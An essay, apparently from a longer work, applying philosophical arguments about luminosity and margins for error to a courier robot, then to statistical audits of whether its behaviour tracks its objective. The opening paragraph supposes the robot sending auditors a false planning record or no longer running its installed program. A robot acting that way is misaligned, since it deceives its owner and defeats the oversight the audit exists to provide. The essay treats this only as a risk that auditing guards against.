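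Giving an outside auditor access to the robot's records is much easier than making the robot independent of its own errors. The robot can send its planner's list to a different system within seconds, but it can't detect an error in its map by consulting the map again. It therefore makes sense for the robot to record its reasons as it plans and for a differently built system to assess them. The robot could still send a false list, so the auditor can run the robot's program on that morning's data until the planner has considered the same number of rounds, then compare the lists. If they differ, either the record is wrong or the robot is no longer running the program its owner installed.

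## Does the margin-for-error argument apply to a machine that reads its own state exactly?

A robot with exact readout has better access to its memory than anyone has to their own brain, so there may be some facts about itself that it could never miss. Many philosophers have thought that people have this sort of access to their own sensations, so that someone who feels cold only has to pay attention to know it. A condition is *luminous* if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are, meaning they will know it if they do what they can to find out. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that hardly any conditions are luminous, and that feeling cold is not.

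### The cold morning

Williamson imagines a person who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning, she concentrates on whether she feels cold. If the morning lasts six hours, it contains 21.6 million milliseconds, and she notices no change from one to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims, which amount to these:

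1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
2. Margin: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. Beginning: she feels cold at dawn.
4. End: she doesn't feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by Luminosity she knows it, and by Margin she still feels cold a millisecond later. If we repeat these two steps 21.6 million times, we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts End. Beginning and End just describe the case, so we have to give up either Luminosity or Margin. Williamson gives up Luminosity, which means that at some point in the morning she feels cold and can't know it, however hard she concentrates. He thinks the same reasoning works for nearly any condition that someone can gradually leave. It doesn't apply to conditions that always hold or never hold.

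Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, distinguishes this argument from the similar-looking paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never stops something from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Margin starts from *knowing* that one feels cold and ends with only *feeling* cold, so we can't chain its instances together without Luminosity, which takes us back from feeling to knowing. He adds that Margin's failure to produce a paradox by itself is no reason to believe it.

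### Why knowledge might need a margin

The main support for Margin is the idea that knowledge has to be safe from error. Srinivasan imagines looking out of a window at a screen, put up by a prankster, that shows a picture of rain. She believes that it is raining, and it is, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. This suggests a requirement we can call *belief safety*: someone knows that a condition holds only if it holds in every very similar case in which they believe that it does.

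Belief safety isn't enough to establish Margin. Suppose the person last feels cold at exactly 9:40, and at that same instant she stops believing that she feels cold. She never has a false belief about it. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, asks why this couldn't happen. We could rule it out by assuming that she always believes what she believed a millisecond earlier, but then she would still believe at noon that she feels cold.

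Srinivasan replies that the very similar cases include some that never happen. Even if the person's belief stopped at the right instant, it could easily have lasted a millisecond longer. Srinivasan's argument relies on the empirical premise that if creatures like us believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot of marbles" is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So at 9:40 there is a very similar possible case in which the person feels as she will a millisecond later and still believes, falsely, that she feels cold. Her true belief at 9:40 isn't safe, and therefore isn't knowledge. Srinivasan calls a case *liminal* when the condition holds in it but fails in an extremely similar case.

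The problem would arise even if the word "cold" weren't vague. Srinivasan also considers a condition with a sharp boundary, experiencing at least 100 units of some sensation. Someone who experiences exactly 100 units is in a liminal case, and by the same reasoning can't know that they meet the condition.

Smithies points out in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* that the margin-for-error principle follows from safety only if our powers of discrimination are limited. He notes that Williamson himself allows someone to know a thing that is false in a very close case, provided they are sensitive enough to the difference between the two cases. An error-free readout might provide that sensitivity.

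### When the belief is part of the feeling

Berker mainly objects that Williamson assumes our beliefs about our feelings can fail to match those feelings. Defenders of luminosity often think the two are connected by their nature, which is called a *constitutive connection*. On one version, if someone has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, she believes that she does only if she does. The false belief that Srinivasan's argument requires would then be impossible. Berker doesn't claim to have shown that the connection exists, but he thinks an argument against luminosity can't just assume that it doesn't.

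Berker contrasts feeling cold with the temperature outside. If I stop believing it is below some temperature outside at the exact instant that stops being true, I have been lucky. Berker says few people would doubt that Williamson's argument works for conditions like the outside temperature.

Weatherson describes one way a feeling and the belief about it might be connected. In his example, Mr Davis sits in a flat that slowly warms up, and the brain state that is his feeling cold is also his belief that he feels cold. The belief therefore stops when the feeling does, and it could never have been false.

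But the sentence "Mr Davis feels cold" is still false a millisecond later. Weatherson uses an example from arithmetic to explain why that doesn't matter. If Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438, he is right, and the sum is 438 in every possible case, but he doesn't know it because he could easily have guessed 338. Weatherson concludes that to test for knowledge, we should ask whether the *belief* could easily have been false, not whether what is believed is true in similar cases.

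Weatherson calls states that work like Mr Davis's *self-presenting*, and thinks very few states could be. He says it is quite implausible that knowing where to buy the best Guinness is one of them. For states that aren't self-presenting, he accepts Williamson's argument.

### Almost believing

Srinivasan has a reply that doesn't depend on the feeling and the belief ever occurring separately. Confidence comes in degrees, so someone can be almost confident enough to believe something. She therefore defends a stricter requirement for knowledge, *confidence safety*: someone knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in every very similar case in which they are at most slightly less confident that it does.

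Suppose belief requires 80% confidence. At 9:40 the person feels cold and is 80% confident that she does. A millisecond later she doesn't feel cold, and her confidence has fallen to 79.99%, so she no longer believes it. Her feeling and her belief have stopped together, as the constitutive connection requires. But she is still almost as confident that she feels cold, which is now false, so by confidence safety she didn't know at 9:40 that she felt cold.

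Berker thinks this requirement is too strong. He imagines someone whose confidence that she feels cold exactly tracks how cold she feels, and who believes that she feels cold exactly when she does. She seems as reliable as anyone could be, yet if knowledge requires confidence safety, she still doesn't know that she feels cold when she is near the boundary.

To show that confidence like this isn't perfectly reliable, Srinivasan describes Henry, who watches glasses fill up. Henry's confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals how full it is. When a glass is only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, though anyone can see that it isn't.

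Srinivasan's harder case is Henrietta, who watches full glasses drain and considers whether each is at least half empty. Henrietta's confidence stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, then climbs steeply, reaching her belief threshold of 80% at exactly half and 100% soon after. All of her beliefs are true, but just before the halfway point she is 79% confident of something false. Srinivasan argues that this prevents her from knowing that the glass is half empty when it reaches exactly half. On this view, confidence is a willingness to act on something, so if Henrietta had several decisions to make just before the halfway point, she would probably base some of them on a falsehood.

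Berker gives an example closer to machines, in which engineers build a light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No physical light changes colour instantly, so by Srinivasan's standard no such light would be reliable the whole time. Berker thinks we could still be right to rely on it.

Srinivasan accepts that a different sort of creature could do better. If Henrietta's confidence that the glass is at least half empty jumped from 0% to 80% at exactly the halfway point, that condition would be luminous for her. Srinivasan claims that people don't work this way.

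Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, accepts confidence safety for the sake of argument and still defends luminosity. He suggests that a belief about a feeling can contain the feeling itself, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. The belief is also about a particular moment, so if Mr Davis believes at 9:40 that he feels *this* at 9:40, his belief doesn't become false when his feeling changes. The reply works better for "I feel this" than for "I feel cold", because to know the second he must also classify the feeling correctly. Weatherson similarly says that his own proposal would fail if the belief used a description of the feeling.

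### Confidence as the chance of relying on something

Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, reject confidence safety as a general rule but still conclude that feeling cold isn't luminous. They define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance, across all nearby cases, that the person relies on it when deciding what to do. Confidence in this sense differs from the probability the person assigns to the claim. Someone who knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and one black one should assign drawing red a probability of 99%. But if he buys a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 on black, he isn't relying on red at all, so his confidence in red is zero.

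A perfectly reliable person would rely on "I feel cold" in exactly those nearby cases where it was true. Her confidence would then equal the share of nearby cases in which she felt cold. Suppose we measure coldness from 0 to 1, she feels cold above some cutoff c, and a case counts as nearby if its coldness is within d of the actual value. If all degrees of coldness are equally likely, her confidence near the cutoff when her coldness is i is

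confidence = (i + d − c) / 2d

Goldstein and Waxman simplify by using c as the confidence threshold for knowledge too. With c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, we get:

| Coldness | Does she feel cold? | Confidence | Does she know that she feels cold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No | 0.50 | No |
| 0.62 | Yes | 0.55 | No |
| 0.65 | Yes | 0.625 | Yes |
| 0.85 | Yes | 1 | Yes |

At 0.62 she feels cold but doesn't know it, because she feels cold in only 55% of the nearby cases and knowledge requires more confidence than that. So luminosity fails even for a perfectly reliable person, and the argument doesn't use confidence safety. At 0.65, confidence safety fails too, because she knows that she feels cold, although at 0.60 she doesn't feel cold and her confidence is 0.50, which is similar in the model to her confidence of 0.625 at 0.65. With c = 0.8 and d = 0.1, confidence safety would hold. Goldstein and Waxman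 find it implausible that a general requirement for knowledge should depend on such details.

By their formula, when c is above a half, the person feels cold without knowing it from c up to c + d(2c − 1), which here is from 0.60 to 0.64. Better discrimination (a smaller d) narrows this band, which disappears when d reaches zero. They suggest that nearby cases are those the person can't tell apart, so a machine that could tell every case from every other would have no such band.

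### Beliefs about beliefs

Even if feeling cold isn't luminous, believing something might be. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, starts from the common view that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. If you ask me whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky rather than examining my mind. My confidence that I *believe* it will rain may therefore depend closely on my confidence that it *will* rain, and De Rizzo considers two forms this dependence might take.

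One possibility is that my confidence that I believe it will rain jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as I am confident enough of rain to believe in it. There is then no very similar case in which I am slightly less confident and wrong, so Srinivasan's reply doesn't apply. The other possibility is that my confidence in rain and my confidence that I believe in it are always equal. De Rizzo argues that confidence safety has no good motivation here, because it exists to deal with limited powers of discrimination, and someone whose confidence matched perfectly wouldn't have those limits.

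De Rizzo illustrates this with a thermometer in a slowly warming liquid and a second device that displays whatever the thermometer reads. Suppose the device shows that the thermometer reads 20 degrees. A moment later the thermometer no longer reads 20, but the display has changed too. De Rizzo thinks it would be wrong to say that the device didn't know the earlier reading.

The example does little to undermine confidence safety. Once the display has moved on to 21, the device has completely dropped the claim that the thermometer reads 20, as in the jump, rather than becoming slightly less confident in it. De Rizzo concedes in a note that the device has no obvious equivalent of partial confidence. It is uncertain whether people's beliefs about their beliefs work in either way, and he describes the support from psychological experiments as indirect. Engineers, however, can build the jump into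 a machine.

### A register that holds 99 or 100

These philosophers wrote mostly about people, so this section extends their arguments to a robot. Suppose the courier stores its battery charge as a number in a *register*, a small piece of memory. The number starts the day at 200 and falls one unit at a time to 0. A *comparator*, a circuit that compares two numbers, checks whether the register holds at least 100. The planner evaluates the long loop only if it does.

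We can apply Williamson's argument to the condition "the register holds at least 100", which is true in the morning and false by the end of the day. Margin becomes the claim that if the robot knows at one count that the register holds at least 100, the register will still hold at least 100 at the next count down. When the count is exactly 100, the next count is 99. So if Margin is true, the robot can't know at 100 that the register holds at least 100.

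None of the reasons for accepting Margin seems to apply, though:

| Reason for accepting Margin | A person | A working comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Belief safety, plus a disposition to believe alike in similar cases | Is disposed to believe "at least 100" at 99 too | Always answers yes at 100 and no at 99 |
| Confidence safety | Is almost as confident at 99 as at 100 | Has no partial confidence at 99 |
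| Goldstein and Waxman's nearby cases | Can't tell 99 from 100, so 99 is nearby | Can tell 99 from 100, so 99 isn't nearby |

The margin-for-error argument therefore gives us no reason to deny that the robot can know, when its register holds exactly 100, that it holds at least 100. The comparator behaves like the imaginary Henrietta whose confidence jumps at the halfway point. Srinivasan doesn't mind if such a creature is possible, because she wants to know whether *we* are luminous. But the possibility matters to someone auditing a robot, because a cheap electronic comparator works this way.

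Berker points out that physical devices don't really jump. A computer stores each binary digit, or bit, as something like a voltage, which changes quickly but smoothly. Engineers therefore leave a gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and make the circuit wait until the voltages have settled before it uses them. In-between voltages do occur, but a well-designed comparator doesn't issue a report during them, so it never gives the planner anything like Henrietta's 79%.

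To escape the margin-for-error argument, a machine must both store its numbers exactly and evaluate them exactly. Suppose the courier that runs on a neural network passes the number through the network instead of a comparator. The network might give "at least 100" a confidence of 0.80 when the number is 100 and 0.79 when it is 99. If the courier's threshold for acting is 0.80, it is in Henrietta's position, and confidence safety implies that when the number is 100, the courier doesn't know it is at least 100.

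The number in the register is also a gauge's reading of the battery, not the charge itself. If the gauge can be wrong by two units, the register might hold 101 when the battery holds 99. The robot would then falsely report that the battery held at least 100 units. Williamson's argument applies to "my battery holds at least 100 units" just as it does to claims about the temperature outside.

### Faults and delays

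Real hardware sometimes makes errors. Suppose the register holds 99, which is 01100011 in binary, and electrical interference flips one bit in the copy on its way to the comparator. Four of the eight possible flips produce a number above 100, and in those cases the comparator will wrongly output yes. If one of those four flips happens in the register itself, the comparator will read the register correctly but its output will still be wrong about the battery.

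The possibility of such faults stops the robot from knowing what its register holds only if they could easily occur. If the hardware makes one mistake in ten years, the possibility of a mistake is probably too remote to matter, much as the bare possibility of hallucinating doesn't stop you from knowing that there is a table in front of you. If the chip is overheating and flips bits every few minutes, the robot could easily have been wrong, so it doesn't know what the register holds.

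This kind of ignorance can also occur far from the boundary. The number 36 is 00100100 in binary and differs from 100 by one bit, so a faulty connection can turn it into 100 with a single flip, while 99 differs from 100 by three bits. A robot with a failing chip therefore can't make itself safe by answering yes only when the number is well above 100. It needs error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect a flip and often repair it.

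The comparator can also burn out. If that happens while the register holds 150, the robot can't find out that the number is at least 100. The condition therefore isn't luminous in the strict sense, which requires that the robot *always* be in a position to know when it holds. At best, it is luminous for a robot whose readout is working. This limit comes from ordinary breakdowns, not from the closeness of 99 to 100.

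Delay is a different problem. The register may drop from 100 to 99 before the comparator's answer reaches the planner, so "the register holds at least 100" is false when it arrives. Berker considers a similar worry about people, who may need longer than a millisecond to decide whether they feel cold. He suggests changing the story so that the person warms up in steps, with enough time at each step to decide. Engineers can similarly hold each count until the answer has arrived.

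The report could also include the time. "The register held at least 100 at 9:40" stays true after the count falls, like the belief about a particular moment in Barz's defence of luminosity. But a robot with only time-stamped reports knows about its recent past rather than its present. If the register holds at least 100 for less time than the robot takes to read it, the robot can never know that the count is at least 100 while it still is.

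### Does the robot know what it reports?

A thermometer can be very reliable, but many people wouldn't say that it *knows* the temperature. De Rizzo talks about what his display device knows without arguing that it knows anything. One possible test comes from Williamson, who holds that to believe something outright is to be willing to use it as a premise in practical reasoning. The courier's planner does something like this when it considers the long loop after the comparator outputs yes. If that output went only to a screen on an engineer's desk, the robot wouldn't be relying on it. Weatherson mentions functionalist views, on which a state can count as a belief because of how it connects inputs to outputs.

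Someone who thinks that knowledge requires consciousness will say that the robot knows nothing. On that view, none of its conditions is luminous, but the margin for error isn't the reason, because the robot would know no more with 200 in its register than with 100.

An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking whether the report is safe, meaning whether it could easily have been false. Barz makes a similar move for people when he recasts Williamson's argument as one about believing safely instead of knowing. (Whether a robot that knows something also knows that it knows it is a separate question.)

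### "My code contains U" and "my behaviour tracks U"

The courier can check whether its code contains U by comparing the line in its memory, character by character, with a reference copy. If someone changes the energy weight from 0.1 to 0.2, the answer changes from "match" to "no match". The check has no partial confidence, and a slightly different line doesn't tend to produce a "match". So, as with the register, the margin-for-error argument doesn't prevent the robot from always being able to know that its code contains U, as long as the hardware works and the line doesn't change while the robot reads it. But the robot learns little from this about whether its behaviour tracks U, because many other components stand between that line and what the robot does.

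"My behaviour tracks U" is a different sort of claim. Suppose the tracking threshold is 0.9, and the courier starts the year with a tracking score of 0.95. Its map slowly goes out of date, and by December its score has fallen to 0.70. The score changes only slightly from one round to the next. At some point the true score is 0.9000, which just meets the threshold, and soon afterwards it is 0.8999, which doesn't.

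The robot can't look this score up in its memory, because the score depends on the best round anyone could drive in the real town, including on streets the map leaves out. Full tracking also depends on what the robot would do if U were different. The robot can only estimate these things, and its estimate will be almost the same at 0.9000 as at 0.8999. If it reports "I track U" in the first case, it could easily report the same in the second, where it would be wrong. By belief safety, then, it doesn't know in the first case that it tracks U. So tracking isn't luminous for this robot, even if it can read every part of its memory exactly.

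Suppose the robot stores its estimate in a register, and its latest audit gives 0.91. The robot can read this number exactly, and a comparator can confirm that it is at least 0.9. The comparator's answer jumps from yes to no, as it does for the battery register, but it jumps when the *estimate* falls below 0.9, and the true score may already be 0.89. The robot can know from the register only that its last audit gave 0.91. Srinivasan's exception requires the jump to come exactly where the condition itself stops holding, both in the actual case and in very similar ones.

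A constitutive connection can't support the claim either, because writing "I track U" in a robot's memory doesn't make the robot deliver parcels. Berker and Weatherson, who defend luminosity for feelings, would probably accept Williamson's argument in this case. The courier's tracking is more like the temperature outside than a feeling of cold, and nothing suggests it is self-presenting.

Some very simple agents could be exceptions. One example is a program that moves a piece around a small grid, where the grid, its rules and the program are all in the same memory. It could calculate exactly what the best policy, a random policy and its own policy would score, and rerun itself with other objectives. With enough time and working hardware, it could determine as exactly as the courier can check its register whether it met the threshold. The courier can't do this because most of what determines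 its score is out in the town.

The argument rules out knowledge only in borderline cases, where the courier robot barely meets the threshold. If the true score is 0.99 and the robot's estimates are never wrong by more than 0.03, then "I track U" is also true in all very similar cases, and the robot may know it.

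## How much uncertainty must remain in any audit of tracking?

Suppose the courier robot's true tracking score is exactly 0.9, so it just meets the threshold. Its engineers run it on simulated rounds and score each one from 0, for a round no better than random driving, to 1, for the best round possible. The true tracking score is the average over an unlimited number of rounds, but the engineers can only average the rounds they have run. Their average will be slightly above 0.9 about half the time and slightly below it otherwise. Running more rounds brings the average closer to 0.9 but doesn't make it more likely to show correctly that the robot meets the threshold.

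### How many trials an estimate takes

The engineers can still work out how close their average is likely to be. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, if n trials are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1, then

P(the average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 40 / (2ε²):

| Margin ε | Trials needed |
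|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. The engineers would need a margin of 0.00005 and about 738 million trials to tell a score of 0.9000 from one of 0.8999. At 100 rounds a day, that would take the robot about 20,000 years. A fast simulator might finish in days, but its answer would be meaningful only if the simulator matched the real town to within one part in ten thousand.

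Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds however much the scores vary. If each trial either succeeds or fails, and about 90% succeed, the bell-curve approximation gives 865 trials for a margin of 0.02, compared with 4,612 under Hoeffding's bound.

Some requirements concern rare failures instead of averages. Suppose the courier must lose a parcel on fewer than one round in 1,000. If its true rate were exactly one in 1,000, it would complete n rounds without a loss with probability 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so 2,995 rounds without a loss show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A test plan that allows one loss needs about 4,740 rounds.

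Robots that meet the requirement often fail this test. A robot that loses a parcel once in 2,000 rounds on average is well within the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 rounds without a loss. To pass 95% of the time, it could lose a parcel only about once in 58,000 rounds.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of situations the robot will meet, that the engineers score them correctly and that the robot stays the same throughout. If the engineers simulate 100 different days and run each one 184 times, the 18,400 scores are not independent, because they cover only 100 days. The engineers must also fix the number of trials in advance. If they check after every trial and stop as soon as the result looks good, each check increases the probability that they stop on a result that looks good only by chance.

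### Why a test needs an indifference region

A better test can't solve the problem at exactly 0.9. Suppose the engineers run a fixed number of trials that each succeed or fail. The chance that the robot passes the test then changes smoothly with its true score. If the test fails at least 95% of robots that score below 0.9, however close to 0.9 they are, it must also fail at least 95% of robots that score exactly 0.9, even though those robots should pass.

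The usual solution is to set aside an *indifference region*, a band around the threshold in which the test gives no guarantee about its verdict. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, use one in *statistical model checking*. Instead of exploring every execution of a program, a statistical model checker simulates a sample of them and tests whether a property holds with at least some required probability. The engineer chooses three numbers:

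- δ, half the width of the indifference region.
- α, the highest acceptable chance of failing a system that is above the region.
- β, the highest acceptable chance of passing one that is below it.

Younes and Simmons adapt a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test needs yes-or-no results. The courier's engineers can get these by counting each round as a success with a probability equal to its score, such as 0.8 for a round that scores 0.8. The long-run success rate then equals the tracking score.

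With a threshold of 0.9 and δ = 0.02, the test compares a robot that scores 0.88 with one that scores 0.92. After each trial, the engineers divide the probability of the results so far at 0.88 by their probability at 0.92. A success multiplies this ratio by 0.88 / 0.92, or about 0.957. A failure multiplies it by 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5, so one failure cancels about nine successes. If α and β are both 5%, the robot fails the test when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. The 2002 paper prints these two verdicts the wrong way round. A robot that starts with 67 successes in a row passes immediately, and one that starts with eight failures in a row fails.

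Wald's approximations, which run slightly low, give these averages:

| True score | Average number of trials | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 65 | Almost none |
| 0.88 | 280 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 480 | About half |
| 0.92 | 310 | 95% |
| 0.97 | 95 | Almost certain |

The test saves effort on robots that are clearly good or clearly bad. It takes longest near the threshold, where its verdict is nearly random. If the true value lies inside the region, Younes and Simmons count either verdict as correct, on the grounds that anyone who chose that δ doesn't care about so small a difference. The error bounds hold everywhere only because no verdict inside the region counts as an error.

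Another approach is to let the test end without a verdict. In *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues describe building a confidence interval and giving a verdict according to which side of it the threshold is on. The probabilistic model checker PRISM offers both methods, and its manual says that the interval method works only if the threshold lies outside the interval. If the courier averages 0.915 over 4,612 trials, the interval runs from 0.895 to 0.935 and contains the threshold, so the engineers can't say whether the courier meets it.

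Even when a test has an error rate of 5%, most of the robots that pass can be bad. If 990 of 1,000 robots are bad and score 0.88, and ten are good and score 0.92, Wald's test will pass about 50 of the bad robots and nine or ten of the good ones.

### Errors in scoring the trials

Younes and Simmons also consider nested tests, where deciding whether a single trial succeeded takes further sampling and may go wrong. To score one of the courier's rounds, the engineers need to know the best possible round that day, which they may have to estimate. Suppose they misjudge up to 1% of successes and up to 1% of failures. A robot that scores 0.92 might then appear to succeed on as few as 0.92 × 0.99 = 91.1% of trials, and one that scores 0.88 on as many as 1 − 0.12 × 0.99 = 88.1%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3, so the test takes longer.

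With errors of up to 5%, the better robot might appear to succeed on only 87.4% of trials and the worse one on 88.6%. Because the worse robot can appear better, no number of trials will reliably tell them apart. The engineers would have to score the trials more accurately or accept a wider indifference region.

### The test's margin and the knower's margin

Williamson's argument against luminosity also depends on cases near a boundary, where a true belief could easily have been false. This margin for error resembles an indifference region, but its width depends on what the knower can tell apart rather than on anyone's choice. An engineer, by contrast, chooses δ and can shrink it by running more trials.

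Engineers can know that an agent meets the threshold even when its score is inside the indifference region. If they prove by some other means that the courier's score is exactly 0.91, they know it's at least 0.9, although Wald's test with δ = 0.02 gives no guarantee at that score.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the robot scores 0.95 and passes, but that evening the owner nearly installs a faulty update that would have cut its score to 0.6 without anyone noticing. The engineers would still have believed that it met the threshold. Their belief is true and the test's error bounds hold, but the belief could easily have been false. If knowledge requires safety from error, the engineers don't know that evening that the robot meets the threshold.

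### Uncertainty that more trials don't reduce

More trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but not the uncertainty about situations that the tests leave out. Suppose it snows on 5% of days in the town, but the simulator has no snow. Even if the engineers knew that the robot averages exactly 0.93 on all other days, its overall score could be anything from 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835, if it scores 0 in the snow, to 0.9335, if it scores 1. This range includes the threshold, and even a million more trials without snow won't narrow it, so somebody has to think of snow and add it to the simulator.

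A vague threshold is a different problem. If the owner only asked for a robot that pursues U "well", reasonable people could set the minimum score anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92. If the robot scores 0.90, the engineers could measure that score perfectly and still not know whether it is good enough. Only the owner can settle this, by choosing a number.

The robot may also change while the engineers test it. Suppose its score falls by 0.0001 a day as its map goes out of date, and the engineers can score 100 real rounds a day. They need 184 days to get a margin of 0.01, by which time the score has dropped by 0.018. Their average describes the robot as it was about three months earlier. A shorter test is more current but has a wider margin:

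| Length of test | Sampling margin | Error from change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 days | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 123 days | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 184 days | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

By this calculation, the total is at least about 0.018, however long the test runs. The engineers could lower this limit by testing several identical robots at once or by estimating how quickly the score falls. Monitoring for drift can show when an old result is no longer useful, but the monitor also needs time to detect a change.

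### When the margin disappears

Some audits have no margin of error. Suppose a program contains a toy courier, a depot and five shops. Each day, each shop either has a parcel waiting or doesn't, which makes 32 possible days. Every trip between two places uses a fixed whole number of units of energy. Even counting rounds that leave some parcels behind, there are only 872 possible rounds across all 32 days, so a computer can score every one.

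Suppose the 32 days are equally likely. Adding up U over all of them, the best possible policy gets 64, a random policy gets 34 and the toy courier gets 61. Its tracking score is

(61 − 34) / (64 − 34) = 27/30 = 0.9

The agent meets the threshold exactly. If it used one more unit of energy on one of the 32 days, its total would be 60.9 and it would fail with a score of 26.9/30, or about 0.897. The computer can always distinguish these cases if it uses exact fractions. No indifference region is necessary, because nobody took a sample. The philosophical margin also disappears if the hardware works, because the program wouldn't report a pass at 26.9/30. The same method could cover changes in the objective if the engineers specify a finite list of objectives to try.

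An audit's margin of uncertainty can sometimes be removed, but this is less likely to be possible when the agent faces too many situations to check or depends on a world nobody has fully described. The toy courier's score of 0.9 is exact for the program's five shops, but in a real town with five shops, roadworks and snow would make the same planner's score uncertain.

### Setting a stricter pass mark

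An owner who needs a score of at least 0.9 can ask the engineers to pass only robots whose *estimated* score is at least 0.92. Suppose they run 4,612 trials that each succeed or fail. These are the approximate chances of passing:

| True score | Pass mark of 0.90 | Pass mark of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.5% | Almost none |
| 0.90 | 50% | Almost none |
| 0.91 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.92 | Almost certain | 50% |
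| 0.93 | Almost certain | Over 99% |

The stricter mark protects the owner from robots that score below 0.9. But a robot that scores 0.92 now has only an even chance of passing, and the test rejects nearly every robot that scores 0.91, though these meet the owner's requirement. With Wald's test, the engineers can get a similar effect by putting the whole indifference region above the threshold, for instance from 0.90 to 0.94.

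A stricter mark is often enough in practice. If a bad courier loses medicines and a rejected one only needs a map update, the owner should be happy to reject a few good robots. It also helps if most robots score well away from the mark. A stricter mark works badly if rejecting a good robot has serious consequences, or if the best robot anyone can build scores 0.91. It also protects only against sampling error. A robot that averages 0.93 in a simulator without snow passes the stricter mark easily but may still score below 0.9 in the town.

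### Does each audit need another audit?

Suppose the courier passes its audit by a wide margin, and its owner asks whether the audit was good enough to trust. If someone audits the audit, the owner can ask the same question about the second one. Philosophers discuss a similar regress under the name *KK principle*, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows, or is in a position to know, that they know it.

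The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* gives a simple reason for doubt. Some theories count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. On such a theory, a reliable audit could let the courier know that it meets the threshold without giving it any way of knowing that it knows.

Each level may also require more than the last. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a teacher who announces a surprise exam for the coming term. The pupils reason that it can't be on the last day, because they would expect it by then. They then rule out the day before in the same way, and continue until no days remain. On one explanation, each further day they rule out requires another level of knowing that they know, and at some point they lack that knowledge.

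Williamson's margins suggest why the levels might run out. Suppose the courier can know that its score is at least a given value only if the score is really 0.02 higher:

| Claim | True score required |
|---|---|
| The robot scores at least 0.9 | 0.90 |
| It knows that it does | 0.92 |
| It knows that it knows | 0.94 |
| It knows that it knows that it knows | 0.96 |

A robot that scores 0.93 knows that it meets the threshold but doesn't know that it knows. Even a robot with a perfect score could reach only five levels of knowledge, because a sixth would require a score of 1.02.

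### Williamson's clock

Williamson argues in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that this result holds much more generally, not just for a fixed margin of 0.02. He imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and no markings. She can rule out some positions for the hand but can't tell exactly where it is, so there is some very small turn of the hand that she couldn't detect. The clock face is the same all the way round, so she couldn't detect another turn of the same size from there either. Yet enough of these turns take the hand to a position that she could rule out at the start.

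In the standard models of knowledge, a person knows whatever is true in every situation they can't rule out. KK holds in these models only if this relation between situations is *transitive*, meaning that if a person in situation A can't rule out B, and in B they couldn't rule out C, then in A they can't rule out C either. The clock example breaks this rule. Williamson's proof lets the observer's eyesight vary between situations and doesn't require her to know how good it is.

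De Florio and Fano (2020), in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, reply that this kind of argument fails in science because scientists state their errors, reporting a length as n ± j rather than n. When De Florio and Fano rewrite Williamson's earlier argument about judging a tree's height in these terms, it stops after one step because its conclusion no longer has the form that the next step needs. But stating the error makes a claim clearer without removing its boundary. A report that the courier scores 0.94 ± 0.02 implies that it scores at least 0.92, and one can still ask whether the robot could know this if its true score were 0.9201.

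### One margin for every level

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK by treating knowledge as information that reaches the knower when conditions are normal. Suppose the courier's estimate is always within 0.02 of its true score under normal conditions, and its register now holds 0.93. In every normal case in which the register holds 0.93, the score is at least 0.91, so the robot knows that it meets the threshold. It knows this in each of those cases for the same reason, so it also knows that it knows, and one margin of 0.02 is enough for every level of knowledge.

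Williamson has two objections. First, what counts as normal can change, so something can be normal before it is normal for it to be normal. His example is women voting shortly after it had become usual. Second, the account assumes people can perfectly identify their own internal states. Even if a brain contained an exact image of the clock, its owner would still have to read the image.

The objection about internal states is strong against people but weak against the courier, which can read its register exactly. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, also object to Williamson's use of a margin principle for reflective knowledge, and their view seems to suit a machine that estimates its score by sampling but reads the result without error. The objection about normality still applies to the courier, because its register doesn't show whether the simulator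 matches the town today. If the simulator doesn't match, the courier may report 0.93 without detecting the mismatch.

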